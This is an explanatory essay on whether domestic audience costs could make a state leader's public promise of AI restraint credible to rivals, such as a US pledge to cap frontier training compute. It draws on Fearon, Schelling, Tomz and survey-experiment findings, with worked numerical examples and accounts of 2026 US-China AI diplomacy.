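# Audience Costs and Promises of AI Restraint

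## What a promise of AI restraint is and why rivals may doubt it

An audience cost is the political penalty a leader suffers at home for breaking a public commitment, apart from what voters think of the resulting policy. The term comes from international relations. Suppose a president vows to defend an ally and then does nothing when it is attacked. Some voters will object because they wanted the ally defended. Others, who never cared about the ally, will object because the president broke a promise, and only this second objection is an audience cost. James Fearon, the political scientist whose models in the 1990s gave the idea its standard form, argued that foreign governments can foresee the penalty and so have a reason to believe what a leader says in public.

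Most research on audience costs deals with threats of force. A promise of restraint is a public commitment not to do something. States have long made such promises about weapons, and researchers now ask whether they could make them about AI. A leader who promises to hold back in AI may later find that breaking the promise would bring an enormous advantage over the country that received it. That country's government knows this when it hears the promise, so it may doubt that the leader will keep it.

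### Not building and not using

A government can promise that nobody under its authority will build AI systems above a stated limit. The limit could apply to the computing power used in training, the process by which a model learns from data. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines such a treaty between NATO members and China. The limit would slow AI progress without stopping it, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models allowed under it. Finke proposes that the signatories raise the limit in steps as the risks come under control. Any signatory could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the time that the fastest construction of a frontier data center has taken so far. A state that withdrew this way would be acting legally, but its rivals and its own voters might still think it had broken its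 promise.

In Finke's scenario, no signatory can switch off another's computers, so the main thing holding the great powers to the deal is the reputational cost of a violation. Much of that would be an international reputation cost, a loss of trust among foreign governments and publics. An audience cost would be a separate penalty imposed by the leader's own voters.

A government can also keep building AI while promising not to use it to threaten a rival's survival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might persuade its adversaries that it would not "trample" them, the paper's word for undermining a country's survival, even if it had AI that made this easy. The paper treats proposals to refrain from building such systems as a different strategy.

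If the United States trained a model above an agreed ceiling and China found out early, China would still have time to respond, for instance by resuming its own training. A promise about use is tested only once the lead exists, and by then the rival may be unable to respond. A ceiling also gives inspectors something to look for. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a project to build superintelligence, an AI far beyond human performance at nearly all mental tasks, would be easy to tell apart from civilian uses of AI. Inspectors have no comparable way to check an intention to spare rivals. But a promise about use is much easier to make, because the leader gives up nothing until it has a lead it is tempted to use.

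Suppose a US president announces in a televised address that American developers will halt all training above a stated amount of computing power as long as China does the same. Beijing makes a matching announcement. Two years later, China has kept its promise as far as anyone can tell, but the president's advisers report that a single training run above the limit would put the United States far ahead.

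This president would be speaking for private companies, which currently do most of the AI development. Beijing might not distinguish much between those companies and the US government. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go. Those writers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. If a company quietly exceeded the limit, Beijing could therefore conclude that the president had lied.

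### The advantage that a rival fears

Patell and Guest, borrowing from a forthcoming work by Coates, define a decisive strategic advantage as a lead so large that its holder could impose its preferred outcomes on rivals and keep doing so. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that superintelligence would give its owners "complete dominance" over everyone else. Others doubt that such a lead is attainable. Coates concludes that sole possession of powerful AI would probably not produce one.

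Much of the dispute is about nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed state can deter a far stronger enemy because the enemy will not risk losing even one major city. To hold a decisive advantage over China or Russia, the United States would have to reduce the expected harm from nuclear retaliation to a level it could accept. Patell and Guest point out that this requires a series of demanding technical conditions to hold at once. Katzke and Futerman, who write of a decisive *military* advantage, add that AI would have to improve military power suddenly. If the improvement were gradual, other states could keep pace with projects of their own, or could see the advantage coming and interfere before it arrived.

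A rival can feel threatened without settling this dispute. If Chinese leaders thought it likely enough that an American project would neutralize their nuclear deterrent, they would have a reason to attack data centers and chip factories before the project was complete. Katzke and Futerman argue that the attacker could use cyber operations or conventional strikes in the hope of keeping the war limited. Estimates of the danger vary widely, and Patell and Guest cite authors at both ends of the range.

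Doubt about the technology also makes reassurance easier. Beijing may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether an American president would use it against China. Patell and Guest observe that a promise might keep China from a desperate step even if it eased only the last of these doubts, and only slightly. If China expected to catch up, the promise might not have to hold forever. Finke cites an estimate that the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about seven months.

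### Why a sincere promise may still fail to reassure

Political scientists distinguish two reasons why states fail to reach or keep a deal that would leave both better off. One is an information problem, which arises because states cannot see each other's intentions or strength. Suppose the president in the example intends to keep the halt and does. Because Chinese intelligence cannot see inside every American data center, it puts the chance of a secret program at one in four and advises its government to start its own. The deal collapses even though neither side wanted to break it. Inspections could have saved it, as could any gesture that only a sincere president would make.

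A commitment problem remains even when a rival knows a government's present intentions perfectly. Even if Beijing were certain that the US president sincerely meant to keep a promise to limit AI training runs, it might also know that in two years a run above the limit will offer a lasting lead, and that whoever is president then will gain by ordering it. Opening more data centers to inspectors today does not change that incentive. Solving the problem requires changing what the future president stands to gain or lose, or removing the option to order the run.

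Audience costs could in principle help with both problems. An insincere leader has more to fear from making a promise if audiences will punish a breach, so making the promise is some evidence of sincerity. The prospect of punishment also makes breaking the promise less attractive later. Patell and Guest note that audience costs can have both effects, which is why a speech alone could matter.

How heavy the penalty for breaking a promise must be depends on what each state would do if it were sure its rival would hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so a promise to stop needs a heavy penalty. Katzke and Futerman think that superintelligence instead presents a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint to a race and will race only if it expects the other to. They reason that a racing state would risk provoking a war, losing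 control of the system, and concentrating so much power at home that its democracy might not survive. If leaders saw it that way, a promise would depend mainly on verification and very little on punishment by voters.

That argument is persuasive when both leaders take the dangers of a race seriously. It is weaker for the president in the example, whose advisers may say that they can control the new system and that China will notice too late. A president who believes them faces the prisoner's dilemma again, and Beijing cannot know in advance what the advisers will say.

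### What governments have promised by late 2026

The president's promise is hypothetical, and actual pledges fall well short of it. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a true but narrow promise of restraint, and both governments gave up little by making it, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision.

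In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and to open a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it remained unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, immediately warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Talking and sending alerts may lower the risk of a misunderstanding, but neither country agreed to limit what AI it builds.

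The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned there that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control. A day later, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has Xi urging both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, but it does not mention a military agreement. Neither side had explained how the agreement would work when Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed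 to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) appeared nine days after the summit.

Bessent's version is the closest thing to a joint American and Chinese promise of AI restraint. It restricts how armed forces use the technology but leaves both countries free to build systems of any size. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could fully comply, with an officer approving every step, and still destroy its rival's independence. In the same interview, Bessent said American labs needed to maintain their lead.

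Other governments have gone further in their written statements. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch government, 2026) lists nine signatory states, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The developers commit to mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training, but do not say when they would use them. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that there are no shared risk limits. Bessent joined the discussions, but neither the United States nor China signed.

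### What the mechanism needs

For audience costs to make the president's promise credible in Beijing, six things have to be true.

1. The pledge is public. Voters cannot hold a president to a private assurance that only Xi heard.
2. Someone notices the breach, and voters learn of it. A training run above the limit would take place inside company data centers, possibly under military secrecy.
3. Voters punish the breach. They have to mind the broken promise itself, and mind it enough to withdraw support from a president whose policy they may like.
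4. The leader expects the punishment. A president who thinks that voters will forget, or who cannot run again, has less to fear.
5. The rival believes all this. Chinese officials have to judge American voters from abroad, and also judge what the president thinks of those voters.
6. The penalty exceeds the gain from breaking the promise.

The last condition is demanding. Let *g* be the value to the president of breaking the promise, *c* the political loss if voters find out and punish the breach, and *q* the president's estimate of the chance that they do both. If nothing else restrains the president, the promise holds only when *q* × *c* is greater than *g*. If the president sees an even chance that voters find out, and an even chance that they punish the breach once they do, *q* is one quarter and the loss must be more than four times the gain.

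Beijing makes its own estimates of these quantities, and they may differ from the president's. If it underestimates *q*, it will keep preparing for a race even though the president is bound, and if it overestimates *q*, it will relax when the president is not bound. It also has to allow for the most aggressive president it can plausibly imagine, who could make the same promise and break it after gaining the lead. Patell and Guest conclude that the penalty would have to outweigh even that president's gains, and they doubt that ordinary audience costs are nearly that large.

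## How domestic punishment is supposed to make a leader's word credible

Leaders usually try to avoid punishment, but the prospect of it can be useful to them. The economist Thomas Schelling explained why in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), arguing that a negotiator's hold over an opponent may depend on "the power to bind oneself". He later recalled, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that he had the idea in graduate school and then kept seeing it at work in the foreign-aid and military negotiations he joined under the Marshall Plan.

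In Schelling's example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. If the buyer just says that $16,000 is the limit, the seller has no reason to believe it. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person and will forfeit $5,000 if the buyer pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost the buyer over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to the buyer. The buyer would therefore walk away, and a seller who sees proof of the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

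The seller's one way out is to offer the third person a modest sum to cancel the bet. Schelling pointed out that this becomes much harder if the buyer has bet with many people. For the same reason, a foreign government cannot easily buy off an electorate. Schelling thought that national negotiators often exploit this by making public statements that stir up opinion at home until they can no longer make concessions. The method fails if either the first demand or the final settlement stays secret, and it leads to deadlock if both sides bind themselves to incompatible positions.

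### Binding a promise

Schelling treated promises separately, because a promise has to reassure the other side rather than corner it. He noted that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. No corporation wants to be sued, but nobody would lend it money if it couldn't be. In his harsher example, a kidnapper would like to free a prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner may sincerely promise silence, but both know that, once free, the prisoner will have no reason to keep quiet. Schelling suggested that the prisoner might commit a shameful act in front of the kidnapper, who could then expose it if the prisoner talked.

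A US president who promises to halt large AI training runs is in a position like the prisoner's. Like the shameful act, a public pledge is meant to make a broken promise punishable. But the Chinese government could not carry out the punishment itself and would have to rely on American voters to do it.

Schelling also saw that some promises are impossible to check. If a country agrees to stimulate its exports "as much as possible", nobody can tell afterwards whether it did. He advised writing such bargains in terms of something visible, even if the parties care about something else, and accepting that the limits will be somewhat arbitrary. A ceiling on computing power follows that advice because it limits something visible, even though Beijing's real worry is what American AI could do.

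His other advice was to divide a large bargain into small ones. Suppose two donors each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does, and each suspects the other of planning to cheat. If they pay in small instalments, neither ever risks more than one instalment. Governments could similarly renew a halt on AI training every few months. This works only while a single breach brings a small gain. If one training run above the ceiling could bring a decisive strategic advantage, cheating once would be worth more than all the future instalments together.

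### A threat with and without a penalty

*The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (Tomz 2009) sets out the simplest model of an audience cost, which has two leaders and three moves. Leader A demands something from leader B and threatens war. B then concedes or resists. If B resists, A has to fight or back down.

Suppose war is worth −2 to A, taking into account the chance of winning, and backing down is worth 0. A would rather back down. B can work this out, so the threat isn't credible and B resists.

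Now suppose A made the threat on television, and voters will impose a penalty of 3 if A backs down. Backing down is now worth −3, which is worse than war at −2, so A would fight. If the prize is not worth a war to B, B concedes, and A gets what it wanted without a war or a penalty. A penalty of 1 would have changed nothing, because backing down at −1 would still have been better than war.

Voters may also punish a leader for fighting. Trager and Vavreck (2011) point out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that a threat loses much of its credibility if the leader would lose more support by going to war than by backing down. If lost popularity lowered the value of war to A by another 2 in the example, war would be worth −4, and a penalty of 3 for backing down would no longer be enough to make A prefer war.

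The same calculation applies to a promise of restraint, with the gain from breaking it in place of the reluctance to fight. But while a leader whose threat succeeds never has to carry it out, a leader who promises restraint has to keep the promise for as long as it lasts, including when breaking it is most tempting.

### Fearon's model of a crisis

Tomz's leaders face a single decision, whereas real confrontations can last for weeks. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a "war of attrition", a contest that each side hopes to win by outlasting the other. Two countries want the same prize, such as a piece of territory. At every moment each leader can attack, back down or escalate, and escalating means holding out in public a little longer. The cost of backing down grows as the confrontation goes on. Özyurt (2014),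 in *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*, restates the payoffs in a simple form:

- If either country attacks before the other has backed down, there is a war, and each country pays its own cost of war, *w*.
- If one country backs down at time *t*, the other gets the prize, worth *v*. The country that backed down pays an audience cost of *c* × *t*, where *c* is the speed at which the cost of retreat rises.

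Each leader knows what war would cost their own country but can only guess what it would cost the other.

Suppose that countries A and B each know what the other stands to lose. Each would lose 6 in a war, and the audience cost of backing down rises by 2 a week for A's leader and by 1 a week for B's. After three weeks, A's leader would lose as much by backing down as by going to war, and from then on A will not back down. B's leader would lose only 3 by backing down, so B would have to give in. B can foresee this on the first day, when it would lose nothing by giving in. It therefore gives in immediately, and A wins because its leader has more to lose at home.

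When leaders cannot see each other's costs, a crisis can go on for some time. Suppose the prize is worth 4.5 and each leader thinks the other's cost of war is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. In the model's equilibrium, where neither leader could do better by changing plans, nobody backs down after the third week. By then, retreat costs A 6 and B 3. If A's cost of war is below 6, its leader would rather fight than retreat at that stage, and so never backs down. If it is above 6, the leader plans to back down at some point during the three weeks. A therefore has a 60 percent chance of standing firm to the end. For B the dividing line is 3, so its chance is 30 percent. B gives in first in about 63 crises out of 100 and A in about 19. The remaining 18 end in war.

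Fearon found that the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down, and he expected that side to be the democracy. He also found that differences in military strength that both sides can observe have no direct effect on who backs down once a crisis has begun. Both governments knew about those differences at the start, so the new information they get from a leader holding out is about how willing that leader is to fight. Leaders who were bluffing drop out as the domestic punishment for retreating grows.

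That last step is the hardest to apply to AI. In a crisis, bluffers reveal themselves within weeks, before the war everyone wants to avoid. An insincere leader who has promised to hold back in AI has no reason to stop pretending until a decisive lead is within reach. Beijing could not tell from two years of good behavior whether the president was sincere or waiting. The domestic punishment for a breach might still grow over time, for instance if the president renewed the pledge at every summit, but that would not expose an insincere leader early.

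### Tying hands and sinking costs

A leader can also show resolve by spending money. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) calls this sinking costs and distinguishes it from tying hands. Leaders tie their hands when they arrange to lose something if they later break their word, and they lose nothing if they keep it. Leaders sink costs when they spend money at once, for example to mobilize troops, and they don't get it back even if the threat succeeds. They have to spend more than a bluffer would be willing to. If looking resolute were worth 2 to a leader who had no intention of fighting, a leader who did intend to fight would have to spend more than 2 to be distinguished from the bluffer.

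Leaders tie their hands when they make a threat that voters would punish them for abandoning. In Fearon's model, this serves leaders better on average than spending money to show resolve, because they lose nothing if the threat works. But it also makes war more likely. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) explains that some opponents will attack whatever the defender has said. A defender who has only spent money can still give way to such an opponent, while one whose voters would punish a retreat severely enough will fight a war it would have preferred to avoid.

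In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method. That result depends on keeping the two methods separate, which is not always possible in practice. Mobilizing an army costs money whatever happens, but it also makes fighting more attractive later by improving the chance of winning. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) models both effects together and finds that leaders can sometimes bluff.

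Leaders can also bluff when voters are too lenient. Sawada and colleagues consider a defender who can create only a small audience cost. An irresolute leader can then make the same public threat as a resolute one and back down if challenged. Opponents know this, so they sometimes test the threat, and sometimes the leader meant it. A weak audience cost can therefore lead to more wars than sinking costs would. This matters because, as Sawada and colleagues note, there is less evidence that audience costs are usually large enough to commit a leader than that they exist.

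Sinking costs would help a promise of AI restraint only with the information problem. If the president compensated American companies for the training runs they had cancelled, the payment would be evidence of sincerity. It would not stop the next president from ordering a run, because the money would be gone either way. A public pledge might stop the next president from ordering one, if voters held that president to it.

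Just as a public threat can push a leader into an unwanted war, a public pledge of restraint could hold a leader to restraint that is no longer wanted. Suppose the president learned that China was secretly training above the ceiling but could not publish the evidence without exposing a spy. Voters who knew about the pledge but not the evidence might punish the president for responding in kind. A penalty strong enough to reassure China would make it even harder for the president to respond.

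### Why voters would punish at all

In his models, Fearon assumes the penalty for backing down rather than deriving it from what voters want. He suggested that a leader who takes a public stand puts the nation's honor and credibility at stake, so that retreating humiliates the country as well as the leader. Others have since looked for reasons voters might punish a retreat that do not depend on national pride.

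Alastair Smith argued in 1998 that voters treat backing down from a threat as evidence about a leader's competence. Competent leaders expect to do well if they have to act, so they are more willing to carry out a threat. A leader who backs down therefore looks less competent, which gives voters who want a competent government a reason to prefer the challenger.

Alexandra Guisinger and Alastair Smith proposed in 2002 that voters punish dishonest leaders to protect their country's reputation for honesty. A country can settle some disputes by talking if other governments believe its leader. If those governments catch the leader in a lie, they stop listening, and the country loses that advantage. Voters can recover it by electing someone who has not lied, as long as foreign governments blame the leader and not the country.

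Voters may also impose no penalty. Tomz lists scholars who expect voters to accept bluffing as a sensible strategy, or to judge a crisis only by how it ends. On another view, voters might even reward a leader who at least tried before conceding.

These accounts give different predictions for a president who promises to hold back in AI and then orders a training run that breaks the promise. Smith's account, which is based on competence, fits this case poorly. Backing down from a threat can look weak or careless, but breaking a promise in order to take the lead may look shrewd. National honor could work in either direction, since some voters would be ashamed of the broken promise and others proud of the lead. The honesty account fits best, because a false promise is as much a lie as a false threat, but its force depends on how much voters think their country will still need others to believe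 it.

### Whether punishment makes sense after the breach

Voters can react only after a breach, when punishment can't undo it, which raises the question of why they would punish the leader at all. Fearon answered informally by comparing voters to an employer who designs a contract for an agent. Voters would want to commit in advance to punishing a leader who escalates and then backs down, because foreign governments would then find the leader's threats more credible.

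This explains why voters would want a reputation for punishing, but not why they would go through with it. On election day they choose between two candidates, and the one who broke the commitment may be better on every other issue. Voters therefore have a commitment problem of their own. Kenneth Schultz raised a related doubt in 1999. Bluffing is sometimes the right move, as in poker, so it is unclear why sensible voters would punish a leader merely for getting caught.

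Smith's explanation passes this test. Voters who remove an incompetent leader are choosing a better future government, and the broken commitment matters to them only as evidence of incompetence. Guisinger and Smith's explanation also passes, but only if the bad reputation ends when the leader leaves office. If Beijing concluded from a broken AI pledge that it could trust no American president, electing a new one would not restore American credibility. Even when a new leader would restore it, voters also care about other issues. Someone who values the incumbent's advantage on taxes and health care at 2, and the restored credibility at 1, will vote for the incumbent.

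Honor is the exception, because angry or ashamed voters may punish a leader without asking what they will gain by it. That makes the penalty less vulnerable to Schultz's objection but harder to predict. A foreign government would have to guess how American voters will feel about a broken promise years later, when circumstances may be quite different.

Punishing a leader for breaking a promise is most clearly rational when the breach suggests incompetence, but that explanation fits a successful breach of AI restraint least well. To punish such a breach, voters would have to care about honesty for its own sake or expect to need the leader's honesty again.

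### When a stronger audience is a disadvantage

In Fearon's 1994 model, a leader always benefits from having voters who punish retreat more severely. Özyurt shows that whether this holds depends on why some leaders refuse to back down. Fearon's leaders refuse only when they prefer war to retreating. Özyurt adds stubborn leaders, whose reasons for never backing down are unrelated to the crisis. They may, for instance, be sure that politicians at home would never ratify a concession. All other leaders are flexible but may imitate the stubborn ones for a while in the hope of winning.

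Take countries A and B again, with A's audience cost rising twice as fast as B's. Each extra week adds a lot to the penalty A's leader would face for backing down, so waiting is worthwhile only if B is quite likely to give in soon. In equilibrium, flexible leaders of B therefore give in at a faster rate than flexible leaders of A. If B is still holding out after two weeks, it looks more convincing than A, since a flexible leader of B would probably have given in by then. B's earlier reputation for stubbornness can outweigh the advantage A gets from its harsher audience.

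Let *z* be the chance that a leader is stubborn, and assume that it is the same in both countries. The country whose audience cost rises faster has the advantage only if

*v* / *w* > *z* / (1 − *z*).

With a prize worth 4.5 and a war costing 6, the left side is 0.75. If three leaders in ten are stubborn, the right side is about 0.43, and A keeps its advantage. If half are stubborn, the right side is 1, and B gains the advantage. A leader with an easily angered public should therefore be wary of public confrontation when the prize is small, when war would go badly, or when the opponent is probably stubborn. Özyurt thinks this may help explain why leaders make firm public threats only occasionally. Britain threatened Iran only mildly during the Abadan crisis of 1951, but gave Argentina serious warnings over the Falklands in 1982.

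The harm comes from how fast the audience cost grows, not from how high it starts. If A's leader starts with a larger penalty than B's and both penalties rise at the same rate, A has the advantage whatever the other numbers are. Özyurt suggests that a free press may be one reason the cost rises quickly.

The size of the penalty can matter in other settings. In the deterrence model of Sawada and colleagues, a defender chooses how large an audience cost to create, up to a maximum. Lowering that maximum can leave the defender better off.

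Özyurt's result could matter while two governments are negotiating a promise of AI restraint, but it does not apply directly to keeping the promise, because neither country wins a prize by outlasting the other. Suppose Washington and Beijing each publicly insisted on a different ceiling for training runs. If the audience costs of giving way rose faster for the American president than for Xi, the president might be the one who had to concede, particularly if each government expected the other to be stubborn. Schelling noted that negotiators who fear such a deadlock may agree to keep their talks secret. The president could likewise keep talks about the ceiling secret and make the public pledge only after both governments had agreed on a number.

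## Experiments on leaders who make threats and back down

Schultz (2001), in *Looking for Audience Costs*, explained why studying what happened to leaders who broke commitments can mislead researchers about whether voters punish them for it. Researchers can observe the penalty only when a leader incurs it, and leaders who expect a heavy penalty avoid breaking their commitments.

Suppose half of all leaders would lose 30 points of public support for backing down from a threat, the other half would lose 5, and only those who would lose less than 10 find bluffing worth the risk. The average penalty across all leaders is 17.5 points. But because only leaders with forgiving voters bluff, a historian who collected every empty threat on record would find an average penalty of 5 and might conclude that voters hardly care. Schultz tested this reasoning with a formal model, brief case studies and computer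 simulations. Studies of observed cases understate both the average penalty and the difference between democracies and other regimes.

The same bias would affect a record of broken AI promises. A president who expected voters to be furious about a training run above the agreed ceiling would probably not order it, and later researchers would have no breach to study. Most of the breaches they could study would come from leaders who expected to go unpunished.

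A survey experiment avoids this problem because the researcher, not the leader, decides who backs down. Respondents read randomly assigned versions of a story, so the groups are alike on average, and any large difference in their answers must come from the version they read.

### An invasion and an empty threat

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) used this method to produce the first direct evidence of audience costs. A nationally representative sample of more than a thousand American adults read about a country that had sent its army to take over a neighbor. In the control group's version, the US president announced that the United States would stay out. In the threat group's version, the president announced that the US military would push the invaders out if they continued, but did nothing when they continued. In both versions, the United States stayed out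 and the invader took over its neighbor. Respondents then said whether they approved of how the president had handled the situation.

The president's rating was 16 percentage points worse in the group that read about the empty threat. Disappointment with American inaction cannot explain the gap, because the United States was equally inactive in both versions. Tomz also varied details such as whether the invader was a democracy and whether the invasion harmed American interests, and the penalty appeared under a wide range of conditions. The penalty was larger when the president displayed or used military force before backing down.

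When Tomz asked respondents why they disapproved, many said that the president had lost credibility or damaged the country's. Tomz called this evidence preliminary. It fits the theory that voters protect their country's reputation for honesty, but a concern for national honor would explain it about as well.

The result applies only partly to a promise of AI restraint. It suggests that many Americans mind when a president's words and actions differ, and mind more when the president has invested more in the commitment. Breaking a pledge that the president repeated at several summits might therefore draw more disapproval than going back on a single remark. But the president in Tomz's story gained nothing by breaking the commitment, while a president who broke an AI promise might gain a great deal.

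### What the penalty is measured against

Tomz compared a president who backs down with one who never made a threat. But a president who has already made a threat must choose between backing down and fighting, and Fearon's model depends on that comparison. Ashworth and Ramsay (2019) point out in *Optimal Domestic Constraints in International Crises* that scholars often treat the two comparisons as interchangeable.

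Suppose 60 percent of voters would approve of a president who stayed out, 44 percent of one who threatened and backed down, and 40 percent of one who threatened and fought. A survey like Tomz's would find an audience cost of 16 points. But approval would be another 4 points lower if the president carried out the threat, which is the weakness in public threats that Trager and Vavreck identified. Tomz had not compared the two penalties, so they ran two large survey experiments that measured approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war.

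Ashworth and Ramsay also worked out what voters would want if they could fix their response in advance. In their model, a leader demands territory from another country, which can offer a settlement or go to war. The leader suffers less from a war than ordinary citizens do, and so may be too willing to fight. Voters do best if they always punish starting a crisis and then settling more than leaving things alone, because this discourages needless crises. Whether they should also punish settling more than fighting depends on how much territory the country already holds and how damaging a war would be. This partly answers Schultz's question about why sensible voters would punish bluffing, but the model assumes that voters later carry out the punishment and does not explain why they would.

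The choice of comparison matters even more when voters like what the leader gains by breaking a promise. Imagine these approval ratings for a US president:

| What the president does | Approval |
|---|---|
| Promises to halt large training runs and keeps the promise | 50% |
| Makes the same promise, then breaks it and takes the lead | 54% |
| Takes the lead without having promised anything | 70% |

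The audience cost here is 16 points, the difference between the last two rows. It is as large as the one Tomz found, yet the president still gains 4 points by breaking the promise, because voters in this example like the lead more than they dislike the broken promise. An experiment could therefore find a real audience cost, and the promise could still fail to restrain the president.

### Punishing the threat or the retreat

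Some voters who disapprove of an empty threat may object to the threat itself. In *Decomposing Audience Costs*, Kertzer and Brutger (2016) tested this by adding a version of the story in which the president makes the threat and then uses force, which let them divide the total penalty for an empty threat into two parts. The belligerence cost is the difference in approval between staying out and carrying out the threat, and the inconsistency cost is the difference between carrying it out and backing down.

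On a seven-point scale, respondents rated the president who backed down 1.36 points below the one who stayed out. The belligerence cost accounted for 0.56 points of this gap and the inconsistency cost for 0.80. About two fifths of the apparent penalty for breaking a commitment was therefore a penalty for getting involved at all. Kertzer and Brutger concluded that earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people care about consistency.

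*The Generalizability of IR Experiments* repeated the study in seven democracies, with about 2,000 people in each comparison. The table shows how many points the leader's rating changed on the seven-point scale.

| Sample | Fights after a threat, compared with staying out | Backs down, compared with fighting | Backs down, compared with staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, original study | −0.56 | −0.80 | −1.36 |
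| United States, repeat | +0.38 | −1.02 | −0.64 |
| Brazil | −0.07 | −0.79 | −0.87 |
| Germany | −0.50 | −0.42 | −0.91 |
| India | +0.53 | −0.82 | −0.29 |
| Israel | −0.55 | −0.20 | −0.75 |
| Japan | +0.08 | −0.73 | −0.65 |
| Nigeria | +1.44 | −1.96 | −0.52 |

Respondents in every country punished leaders for empty threats, so the basic finding holds well beyond the United States, but the size of the penalty is less stable. In the repeat, the American penalty was less than half the original, and the belligerence cost turned into a reward. One possible reason is that American support for Ukraine had made intervention more popular, though the evidence is only suggestive.

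Attitudes to force explain some of the variation. Kertzer and Brutger had found that doves punish a leader for belligerence while hawks reward it, and the seven-country data show the same split. The most dovish respondents would take an estimated half a point off a leader who threatened and fought, while the most hawkish would add about 0.9. Hawks were also harsher on leaders who backed down. The most hawkish would take off about 1.35 points for backing down rather than fighting, compared with about 0.4 for the most dovish.

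These figures probably overstate how much hawks care about consistency itself. A leader who backs down has both broken a commitment and failed to fight, so a hawk has two reasons to object. The national results fit this explanation. Nigerians rewarded the use of force most and punished backing down from it most, while Israelis were the most critical of using force and the most forgiving of a leader who decided against it.

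A president who broke a promise of AI restraint to get ahead of China would be acting after promising not to, the reverse of backing down from a threat. Hawks might object to the broken promise but welcome the lead, so their reaction to an abandoned threat is a poor guide to how they would respond. Doves might object to both the broken promise and the race, but their objection to the race would be a judgment of the policy, not an audience cost. Separating the two objections requires a story in which a leader promises not to act and then acts. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* (Levy, McKoy, Poast and colleagues, 2015) tested such a story.

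A president with a hawkish base might lose few supporters by breaking a promise of restraint. A president with a dovish base could lose more, but would also be less likely to want to break the promise.

### Inconsistency or incompetence

William Nomikos and Nicholas Sambanis raised a more basic objection in *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019). Respondents fill in what a short story leaves out. They may assume that a president who stayed out of a war had a good reason, but that something went wrong for a president who made a threat and then backed down. They may then rate the second president lower for seeming incompetent, even if they do not care about the broken commitment.

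Nomikos and Sambanis call this loss an incompetence cost. They define competence as a leader's ability to deliver the outcome voters want or expect. In one experiment, they told some respondents that the president's Pentagon advisers expected an intervention to succeed, and told others that the advisers did not. They wanted respondents to have the same expectations whether they read about a president who stayed out or one who backed down. When respondents expected success, they thought less of a president who stayed out, so the extra penalty for backing down shrank.

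Nomikos (2019) reports in *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* that incompetence accounted for a 28 percent drop in approval, far more than inconsistency did. The seven-country study does not settle which matters more, because it used the older type of scenario, which gave no information about the likely outcome.

Nomikos and Sambanis also had some Americans read about a foreign leader who backed down from a threat, and these readers minded too. They should not have minded if voters punish empty threats to defend their own nation's reputation. Nomikos takes this as evidence that people dislike inconsistency in any politician. That weakens the explanation based on national reputation, but a president still loses support if voters are punishing inconsistency instead.

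If voters care mainly about outcomes, a threat to do something unpopular will not bind a leader. Nomikos gives the example of American threats against Iran. A poll found that only 12 percent of Americans supported a preemptive attack, so Nomikos expects most voters to forgive a president who threatened one and then did nothing.

Like Smith's theory about competence, this reasoning implies that a president who broke an AI promise and won a lead that voters wanted would face little punishment from them. The penalty would be heavy mainly if the secret training run failed, caused an accident or provoked China into a dangerous response. A president who kept the promise while China pulled ahead might even look incompetent for keeping it. Voters who feared the technology more than China would judge these outcomes differently, so the penalty would depend on which outcome voters wanted.

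### From approval to votes

Approval ratings from hypothetical stories are good evidence that people respond when someone points out a gap between a leader's words and actions, but the ratings cannot show how many votes a leader would lose.

Suppose an empty threat turns 16 voters in every hundred from approval to disapproval. Ten of them may already have planned to vote for the opposition, and four may dislike the president's opponent too much to switch. The president then loses two votes in a hundred, which could decide a close election but would hardly matter in a safe one. A fall of one point on a seven-point approval scale is even harder to convert into votes, because many people may have become slightly less enthusiastic without anyone changing sides.

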